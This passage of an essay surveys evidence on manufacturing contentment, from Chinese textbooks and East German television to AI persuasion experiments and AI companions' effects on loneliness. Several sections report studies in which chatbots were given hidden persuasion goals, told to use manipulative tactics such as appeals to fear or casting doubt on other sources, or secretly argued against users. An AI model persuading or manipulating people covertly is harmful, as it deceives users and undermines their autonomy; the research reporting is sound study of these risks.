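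Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates answered, though the response rate was about the same among students taught from either set of books. A more important limit is that the government had written both sets, so the study measures the effect of one revision. It can't show what would happen if rulers controlled a child's whole education from infancy.

The attitudes that textbooks instill may also be easier to undo than to instill. Chen and Yang estimate that reading uncensored news changed the attitudes of about 45% of the students who did not already hold the more critical view (the median across their questions). The textbooks changed the attitudes of a smaller share of very similar students. The comparison is rough because the topics and years differ, but it suggests that rulers who control only the schools can't count on students continuing to believe what they were taught.

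### Contentment from a foreign television set

Many scholars believed that West German television helped bring down communism by showing East Germans a richer and freer life. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, tested this with a formerly secret survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults. A state youth institute had carried it out between November 1988 and February 1989. In seven of the eight districts surveyed, nearly everyone watched West German channels. In the eighth, Dresden, where hills and distance blocked the signal, 64% never did.

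Kern and Hainmueller compared districts rather than viewers with non-viewers, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch West German television. East Germans rarely moved house, so few could have left Dresden for better reception. The share who watched at least occasionally was about 67 percentage points higher outside Dresden than in it. Dividing the gap in support for the regime by this gap in viewing gives the effect of West German television on those who watched only because they could receive it.

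Watching West German television raised support for the East German regime by between 11% and 15%, depending on the question. It may have done so by showing unemployment and crime in the West, or by offering an escape from a dull life under communism. The evidence favours escape. Viewing raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It also seemed to lower attachment to West Germany, but by less than half as much, and that result could be due to chance.

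People's behaviour supports the same conclusion. East Germans could lose their jobs for applying for a visa to leave the country, so applications were a serious sign of discontent. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district with no West German television signal averaged 6.0 new applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least a partial signal.

When the East German postal department wanted to remove an illegal satellite dish in the town of Weissenberg, the mayor and local party officials objected. They said residents were "much more content" since getting West German television and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. In August 1988 East Germany's leaders allowed almost all private use of satellite dishes.

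Here the rulers gained support by letting people have something they already wanted. East Germans wanted entertainment enough to pay for shared aerials, and having it seems to have made their other shortages easier to bear. Kern and Hainmueller have no evidence that viewers stopped wanting the goods and foreign travel they saw on screen. The Berlin Wall fell nine months after the survey ended, so any calming effect did not save the regime, though a regime can collapse for many reasons besides discontent among the young. The main comparison depends heavily on one district, but a smaller comparison using 167 people from Greifswald, a northern town with poor reception, gave a similar result.

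Television may make people more content even where they have plenty of other things to do. Chadi and Hoffmann (2023), in *Television, Health, and Happiness*, studied parts of West Germany that could receive commercial channels over the air. They found that access raised life satisfaction and the extra viewing did not harm health. Rulers could therefore offer entertainment as a real but limited benefit while withholding other things.

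Entertainment can also have lasting political effects. Mediaset, the television network owned by the businessman Silvio Berlusconi, reached different parts of Italy at different times in the early 1980s. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, found that people with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994, and the difference persisted for five elections. According to an earlier version of the paper, the network showed only light entertainment before 1985, so political broadcasts in those years do not explain the difference.

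The effect came from heavy viewers, meaning the very young and the elderly. People who had watched as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and Durante and colleagues argue that this made them more vulnerable to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. If so, years of light entertainment weakened the abilities people use to form political beliefs and wants, without teaching them particular beliefs or wants. Nussbaum would count that as a loss of inner capacity. But this explanation doesn't cover the elderly, and a vote for a populist may express either discontent or contentment.

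### Preferences that outlast a regime

German attitudes after reunification provide evidence about lasting changes in wants. East Germans had lived under communism while West Germans had not, and few had chosen their side for its economic system. *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) found that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did after reunification. The 2005 working paper, *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, reports that this held even after allowing for differences in economic incentives. The difference was greatest among older East Germans, who had spent longer under communism. The working paper estimated that preferences would take one to two generations to converge completely.

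That estimate may be too low. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) extended the analysis and found that East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification. The two groups' preferences were converging, but more and more slowly. Data on Germans born after reunification suggested that parents were passing on the old preferences.

By contrast, Beijing students changed their opinion of the government within 18 months. The two cases differ in almost every respect, but they fit the idea that people's beliefs about their rulers change faster than their wants about how society should work. If rulers managed to change those wants, the change might therefore last longer, and parents could pass the new wants on to their children without being asked.

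What changed the East Germans is less clear. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the research, gives two possible causes. Schools may have indoctrinated people in the virtues of communism, or people may have got used to a state that did a great deal for them. If the second explanation is right, rulers changed what people wanted by changing daily life, and controlling schools was not essential.

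East Germans came to want more from the state, which would also disappoint rulers who hoped to save money. This did not keep their rulers in power. People can get rid of a government and still want what it provided, so rulers who shape wants can't be sure of loyalty.

### State media in the answers of AI models

Censorship and propaganda can now also reach people through AI systems. Language models learn from text, some of which governments have written or controlled. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this text affects the models' answers about politics.

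The researchers began with an open collection of training text called CulturaX. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, contained passages matching media coordinated by the Chinese state. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Companies don't usually publish their training data, so they tested commercial models by giving them the first halves of distinctive state-media phrases. The models supplied the expected endings 3–10% of the time, at least as often as for ordinary web text, which suggests the models had trained on such material.

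To test whether this material changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Llama-2-13b, an open model, further on it. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The researchers then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable in 75% of cases. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

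The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and the training experiment used a small model that is now old. But the researchers later repeated the audits on newer models, and every model still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. These tests don't measure whether readers believe the answers, which depends on how persuasive conversations with AI are. They also concern beliefs about governments and leaders, not what people want from life.

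Still, the finding means that foreign chatbots are not a reliable way around censorship. A student in Beijing could get past the firewall, ask a foreign chatbot about her government in Chinese, and receive an answer that state newspapers had helped to shape, even if the company that made the chatbot never intended this. Governments also have a new reason to control the press, because even articles with few readers can influence widely used chatbots.

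### AI tutors in public schools

Governments have begun to bring AI chatbots into schools. In December 2025, xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, announced an agreement with El Salvador's government to put its chatbot Grok into more than 5,000 public schools within two years. The company called this the world's first nationwide AI education programme and said it would reach over a million students. The tutoring would follow the curriculum and adapt to each student's pace, preferences and level.

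LexisNexis' *El Salvador to use Elon Musk's Grok in public education*, a reposted news report, notes that President Nayib Bukele was already reforming schools with a focus on discipline and courtesy, and had banned "inclusive language". France was then investigating Grok for alleged Holocaust denial. Basenor's *Grok in El Salvador's Classrooms*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Musk was still promoting Grok's use in the schools in August 2026, but his promotion is little evidence of how many classrooms use it.

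Basenor lists mathematics, science and language arts as the core subjects, which differ greatly from China's Politics course. Good tutoring in these core subjects could give poor children more choices, including the chance to leave. But a government could later use the same system to teach other things, and outsiders would find this harder to detect than a new textbook. Cantoni and colleagues could compare China's old and new textbooks because nearly the whole country used the same ones. They took 67 words reflecting the government's aims from an official memo and showed that most were more common in the new books. A tutor that adapts to each child has no common text, so researchers would need access to the conversations.

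The rollout could still provide a good test if schools receive the tutor at different times. Researchers could compare pupils who have it with similar pupils who are waiting, much as Cantoni and colleagues compared students who had used different textbooks. They could ask both groups what they believe about the government and what they hope to do after leaving school. The study would have to start before the last schools get the tutor.

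## How far AI conversation can change what people believe and want

An AI companion can talk with one person every day for years and adjust to what she says, whereas a schoolbook gives every pupil the same lesson. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that much more powerful models could probably brainwash "many (most?) people" into any ideology or attitude if they were part of people's daily lives for months or years. He thinks an unscrupulous leader could use such models to keep a population loyal under repression that would normally cause a revolt.

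Amodei offers little evidence for this. He mentions "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions during long exchanges with a chatbot, and people who treat chatbots as girlfriends. These cases suggest that a chatbot can affect some people deeply. But rulers would need to choose the effect in advance and produce it in most people. Experiments on AI persuasion are better evidence of whether they could.

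### Nine minutes of argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told each model to persuade participants of a particular position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

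The average condition moved people 9.4 points further than a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. That would take a typical opponent from 30 on the scale to about 56, which is mild support. Talking with GPT-4o also moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

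The researchers compared eight ways of arguing, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. Presenting a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more movement.

Information about the person helped much less. Some models had participants' initial views and their reasons for them, and some also used details such as age and political party. This added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. The result is weak evidence against Amodei, who expects an agent's knowledge of its user to make it far more powerful than ordinary propaganda. It is weak because an AI companion that had talked with someone for ten years would have much more information than these models did, including which arguments had worked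 on that person before.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues predict a gain of about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Adjustments made after this training mattered more, and two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most, then had a chatbot generate at least twelve replies at each turn and send the one with the highest prediction. This made a small open model about as persuasive as a standard version of GPT-4o, so rulers would not need the world's best AI to persuade people this well.

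The more persuasive systems were also less accurate. Across the experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but in the most persuasive conditions about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to invent facts was no more convincing. The models may have run out of good evidence because they made so many claims.

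### Petitions, investments and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also measured what people did after a conversation. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an initial opinion, then either talked with the model Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with arguments mainly for one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In half of the conversations they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the rest they told it not to deceive anyone.

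The table gives the share of people who changed sides, among those who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model. The percentages come from the researchers' counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | Read cards | Talked with AI that had only a goal | Talked with AI told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

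The model did best in finance, where participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Both funds were fictional, so nobody had a long-held opinion to give up, but that can't fully explain the result because the food supplements in the health experiments were fictional too. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model dull on medical subjects, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive.

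Behaviour changed less than opinion. After reading the policy cards, 34% of people agreed to sign a petition supporting the view they now held, compared with 39% and 40% after the two kinds of conversation. In finance, 52% of card readers staked a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 60% and 62% after the conversations. The conversations did not clearly affect whether people gave up part of a bonus to support a campaign group or to try a supplement.

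The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its policy replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not instructed to, yet the two versions were equally effective on policy. In finance, the manipulative version was better only at strengthening views people already held. In the policy conversations, people changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, but they suggest that inspectors could not judge how much a system was changing people just by counting its manipulative tactics. They would also have to measure how the people changed.

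The results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so rulers could not assume that a method tested on one population would work on another.

### What is left after ten months

Rulers would need changes that lasted long after a conversation ended. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer and compared newer models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems were more persuasive than every human group. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human. The AI also raised over three times as much extra money for Save the Children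 as the canvassers did.

In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants to rate the political statements again, and 2,782 did, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

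A lasting shift of 1.9 points is small, but an AI companion could have many such conversations. If each one caused a permanent shift of 1.9 points and the effects added up, one conversation a month would move a person about 23 points in a year. The uncertainty in the estimate alone means the yearly total could be anywhere from 5 to 40 points. The effects may not add up at all, because a person who has already heard the best arguments may not respond to them again. Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversation as a question for future work. *Talk2AI* (2026) introduces data for studying it, from 770 Italian adults who talked with persuasive AI systems in four separate rounds.

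The most relevant experiment so far, however, found that hidden persuasion had little effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One was secretly designed to argue against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another was an ordinary chatbot, and some of its users also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. On a two-answer question about the policy, eight weeks of hidden argument moved people by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

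This result is a serious problem for Amodei's prediction because the experiment tested something like his scenario, a chatbot in everyday use for eight weeks with a purpose its users didn't know about. However, Kalla's chatbot discussed the subject only when users raised it, and few people chat about economic policy often. A companion working for rulers could bring up a subject itself and return to it every day. Eight weeks is also short compared with the ten years that the mother in the ten-wants example spent with her companion. The experiment shows that occasional hidden argument does very little, but it didn't test frequent argument.

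### From opinions to wants

Most of these experiments changed people's opinions about a policy or a product. To manufacture contentment, rulers would have to change what people want from life.

Facts can change what people want as a means to something else. Suppose a woman wants to go to medical school because she hopes to become a surgeon, and her companion convinces her that hospitals no longer hire human surgeons. She may stop wanting to go, but she still wants to be a surgeon, and would apply again if she learned that the companion had lied. If she wants to study medicine for its own sake, facts about jobs give her no reason to stop. Supplying large amounts of information, the most effective technique in the political experiments, therefore seems better suited to changing beliefs than to changing what people want most.

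A few experiments come closer to the kind of change that rulers would need. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a study of 400 people in which a conversation with an AI moderately increased their general readiness to accept that they might be wrong. The increase was just as large two weeks later. This suggests that conversation can affect something broader than one opinion. But two weeks is a short time, and many people would be glad to become humbler. It would probably be harder to talk someone out of an ambition they treasure.

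*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgements, a narrower finding than its title suggests. The changes were still visible after 14 to 16 days, in 47 people with an average age of under 23. The paper calls for studies lasting months or years.

*Whale You Go Green?* (2026) studied product choices by randomly assigning 576 Americans to different conditions, including conversations with animated AI characters, one of them a beluga whale. When participants returned for a second session, before any further persuasion, only the beluga group still chose greener products more often than people who had received no treatment. A character that people feel for may have a more lasting effect on choices than plain text does, though one result from one group is weak evidence.

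All of these experiments that reported participants' ages used adults or young adults, so they are more informative about the mother than about her daughter, whose tutors had no earlier wants to overcome. No experiment described here tested anything like the daughter's tutoring, and ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers try to remove a child's curiosity.

### Paying people to listen

The researchers paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI persuasion faces a "critical bottleneck" outside experiments, because it is unclear how many people would choose to have long, demanding conversations about politics. They added in a 2026 paper that systems also have to reach people, and that how often people encounter a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

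Political campaigns and intelligence agencies can already use highly persuasive AI, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of it working in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that turning the ability into real influence may be harder than it looks in experiments. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), American campaigns were still experimenting in October 2026 with using AI to exchange text messages with voters. They did this mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, though voters can easily delete such messages.

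Rulers who owned everyone's assistant could reach people much more easily, because people would come to the assistant whenever they needed something done. Companies are already building such assistants. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases unprompted, through whatever accounts the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg said in October that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half. An agent with this much access could learn whom its user writes to and what she buys, and could choose which news to show her. Amodei includes AI companies among those who might misuse such a position.

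Rulers who own the assistant would still need people to engage with its arguments, since Kalla's participants used their chatbots for eight weeks and barely changed their minds. Rulers could pay people to engage. Small payments were enough to get the Beijing students to read foreign news. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour in 2026, and the typical conversation took 14 minutes. At that rate, a conversation a week would cost about £146 per person per year. Rulers could also make the conversations part of school or a condition of receiving an allowance.

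Paid listeners might still argue back, but they seem to do so less with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in trying to persuade a machine whose opinion they assume is fixed. If so, rulers would not need to disguise their AI companions as human, and disclosing that they are AI might even help the rulers.

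### Rival advisers

If one AI can talk a person into something, another might be able to talk her out of it. Amodei argues that this kind of defence requires comparably powerful AI, so it depends on how evenly such AI is distributed. He fears that whoever leads could use each generation of AI to build the next and move further ahead. Even if several governments had equally powerful systems, each could use its own against a population that had none.

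*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, so the truth had no consistent advantage. People trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief, which gives some reason to think that rival advisers would help.

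A correction can only help people who receive it. Costello and colleagues supplied both the misleading argument and the correction in their experiments. Outside an experiment, a woman would have to suspect that her AI companion had misled her, or be curious enough to ask another. She might not suspect anything. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in their 2026 conversations and found almost no relation between how many were false and whether people thought their partner had lied. The companion could also warn her against its rivals. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, casting doubt on other sources was one of the few manipulative tactics associated with more change.

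Competition between advisers also offers little protection if they all run on the same company's model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a dispute use the best AI, the companies that supply it can favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Two newspapers with opposing politics could each offer readers a helpful AI adviser that would not criticise the company that built both. Using models from independent companies would offer more protection, though these can still share a bias if they were trained on the same state-controlled press.

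A single model can also have its own safeguards. Costello and colleagues found that telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Rulers who controlled the models could remove both safeguards. They might not need to, because an AI can persuade people with carefully chosen true statements. For example, a companion could put a girl off university by telling her only about bored students and unemployed graduates.

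If one party controlled every AI adviser, no independent adviser would be left to mention alternatives. Amodei wants AI companies to consider publicly committing not to use their products for propaganda, and wants democracies to treat mass propaganda by their own governments as entirely illegitimate. Such rules, like limits on how far an AI system may change what someone believes or wants, would have to be in place while people still had leverage.

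Even an independent adviser might struggle to help a woman who had simply lost interest in studying, since correcting her beliefs would not restore her interest. It could try to make her want to study again, but then it would also be shaping her wants, and she would need some way to decide which adviser to trust.

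## Whether AI companions make people content

Rulers might not need to talk people out of what they want if AI companions could keep them happy just by being good company. In a survey of 2,028 British adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT. But people can use something a lot without becoming happier.

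Most research on AI companions measures loneliness, which psychologists define as a gap between the social connection a person has and the connection she wants. An AI companion could close that gap by being company for her or by helping her see more of other people. It could also close the gap by leading her to want less company, which would be manufactured contentment.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

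The most encouraging results come from short experiments. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt before and after a single session of talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the other person, and more than the videos. People had underestimated how much the companion would help.

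De Freitas and colleagues varied the chatbot to find out why it helped. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a deliberately useless bot had no effect and a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect. One 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic bot had the largest effect. De Freitas and colleagues attribute much of the relief to "feeling heard", the impression that someone has listened with attention and respect and understood you. In another experiment, people talked to an AI companion every day for a week, and their loneliness fell consistently.

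These experiments randomly assigned people to AI companions or real alternatives, so they are good evidence that a conversation with AI can make someone feel less lonely soon afterwards. That might be enough for rulers if people could get the same relief every day, as Huxley's workers do from soma. But a week is too short to show whether people who rely on a companion end up less lonely than they would have been without it.

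### What several weeks do

Longer experiments are less encouraging. In one, first-year university students texted either a chatbot or another first-year student they didn't know every day for two weeks, while a third group wrote a sentence a day in a journal. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot or kept a journal.

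The chatbot did improve students' mood after each conversation and expressed more empathy than the human partners did, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). So its empathetic replies helped briefly, but not over two weeks. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the research, suspects that people also need to give something back, which a chatbot never requires.

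*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. In the largest experiment, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The people asked to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone.

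They nevertheless rated their AI conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune report on the 12,365 participants. A company that judged its product by asking users about their last conversation would have concluded that it was doing them good. Fréget suggested to Fortune that some conversations may have reinforced grievances or prolonged brooding, leaving people less inclined to call somebody or go out.

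This experiment also has limits. The researchers assigned the conversations to people who might never have sought them, and people who choose a companion may benefit more. Participants recorded their own compliance and necessarily knew which group they were in. The effect may also have been small. In their advance plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik aimed to detect differences as small as 0.06 standard deviations. If people's answers about life satisfaction typically vary by about two points on the 0–10 scale, that is roughly a tenth of a point, a change few people would notice in themselves.

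Results from an experiment that took AI away are consistent with the evidence above. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who gave them up for longer became less lonely (a coefficient of −0.10) and saw more people in person. The difference remained two weeks after they started using AI again (−0.16). The effects were small, and participants may have made a point of seeing friends because they knew they were taking a break.

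Few of these users had wanted a companion, since 84.4% said they used AI most often for productivity. During the break, they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. In the AI scenario, machines would do all the work, so people would have far fewer reasons to need each other. If requests like asking a colleague to check a letter are part of what keeps people in touch, losing them would be a problem that friendlier companions wouldn't solve.

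The French result also bears on whether AI changes how much company people want. Participants spent less time with friends and family and felt lonelier. If the chatbot had reduced their desire for human company as fast as it reduced the company itself, they should not have felt lonelier. So the desire seems to have survived, which fits Nussbaum's view that culture can weaken some human wants but not remove them. But the participants were adults who had grown up among people, and they talked to a chatbot for only four weeks.

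### Following users for a year

Researchers have followed people who chose for themselves whether to use AI companions, but nobody has randomly assigned people to have one for a year. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. They asked participants how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as advice on life decisions or regular conversation, and how emotionally isolated they had felt.

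People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who used chatbots more in this way also tended to feel more isolated four months later, but only when Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

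Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, adds that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and that between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. Folk and Dunn also asked about events such as house moves and breakups, in case these explained the pattern, but they could not rule out every such cause. For example, someone who slowly falls out with her family might feel lonelier and talk to a chatbot more, without the chatbot causing the loneliness.

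*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study since published in Nature Human Behaviour, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Of these, 237 also shared their chat histories, totalling 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% of users said companionship was their main reason for using the service, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

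Users whose main reason for using the chatbot was companionship had lower well-being than others (a coefficient of −0.48, or roughly half a standard deviation). The gap was wider among those who used the service intensively or told the chatbot more about themselves. Yet among users as a whole, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. This makes it hard to blame the lower well-being on time spent with chatbots, and suggests that people's reasons for using them matter.

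The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether confiding in a chatbot made people unhappy or unhappy people had more to confide. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were slightly more likely to seek companionship from the service, which gives the second explanation some support. The data don't fully support the causal suggestion in a headline from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

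*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed up 439 of the 1,182 Character.AI users the same group had surveyed about a year earlier. Many users had become more attached. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described theirs as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217. People who used companions intensively at first tended to still do so a year later, and the intensive users at that point had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people.

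These links were tiny. A user whose engagement was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being through spending less time with people. The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once, so it can't show whether people saw less of their friends because they had a chatbot or used the chatbot because they were already seeing less of their friends. The French experiment makes the first explanation more plausible than these surveys alone would.

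### Wanting and liking

The work of the American neuroscientist Kent Berridge offers one explanation for why people keep using AI companions even if the companions do little for their well-being. Berridge distinguished "wanting", the drive to seek something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but they depend on partly different processes in the brain.

Rats lick their lips in a recognisable way when they taste sugar. Berridge and his colleagues found that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, still did this when sugar was put in their mouths. But they made no effort to get food and would have starved beside it. Increasing dopamine can make animals work harder for a sweet reward without showing any more sign of enjoying it. Berridge and Terry Robinson used this distinction between wanting and enjoying to explain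 why people addicted to drugs may crave them more and more while enjoying them less.

Companies can easily measure how often people open an app, how long they stay and whether they renew. These figures mostly track how much people want to use the app. A companion that says it missed its user, or breaks off a story at an exciting point, can bring the user back the next day without making the conversation any better. If the company keeps whichever features increase use, people may come to seek out the product more without enjoying it more.

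Kirk and colleagues tested whether AI companions separate wanting from liking in this way. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and shared "personal" details. In one group, 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation during the month.

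After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people became sadder each week about saying goodbye, especially if their version was warm, and those with warm versions were more likely to intend to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Gausen described this pattern in her talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute.

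Wanting and liking separated much less than in Berridge's rats. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about 3 points over the month, and the rest of the change came from people growing fonder of the cold ones. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Sadness at parting also doesn't prove that wanting has separated from liking, since people feel it about friends they like very much.

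Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement fades in good human relationships too, while attachment grows. But people in those relationships usually come to feel better understood, whereas participants' sense of being understood by and connected to the AI fell by 1.7 points a week. This difference makes their interpretation more persuasive, though four weeks is a short time to judge a relationship.

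The experiment also suggests that commercial products will settle on moderate warmth. Moderately warm versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while people found very warm ones off-putting. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. They warn that companies which train models on people's immediate preferences will overestimate how much people like this behaviour in the long run.

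Wanting without liking also matters to theories of welfare. A hedonist would give a companion no credit for making users miss it. On a simple desire theory, each satisfied urge to open the app might count as a gain. It would not on Heathwood's later version, because his distinction between attraction and a mere disposition to pursue something is close to Berridge's. If rulers judged AI companions by hours of use, they could report a great success that would count as one only on the simple desire theory.

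Calling most heavy users addicts would be going too far. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found no agreed definition of addiction or dependence. Some researchers treated the two as the same, others distinguished them, and several didn't define their terms. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT and a man who can't sleep without saying goodnight to his AI girlfriend might both count as dependent.

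Studies found that people who depended emotionally on AI tended to be lonelier and more anxious about relationships, and that compulsive users tended to be more depressed and to have lower self-esteem. But nearly all the studies were surveys, mostly taken at a single time, and more than half used university students. They can't establish that companions cause addiction. Nor can they establish that attachment to a companion is a disorder, since people also get attached to pets and fictional characters without harm.

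### A companion built for contentment

Companies have a reason to design AI companions that encourage use, because their customers could stop paying. Rulers who supplied companions for free would not need the revenue, and if they had promised a contented population, they could tell designers to maximise contentment rather than use.

Designers would then have to ask people how their lives were going weeks later, rather than how much they had enjoyed the last conversation. They would also take companions away from some people for a while, as Zhao and colleagues did, and drop any feature that left users worse off than people without it. A companion designed this way might end conversations early, remind its user to ring her sister or introduce her to a neighbour who shared her interests.

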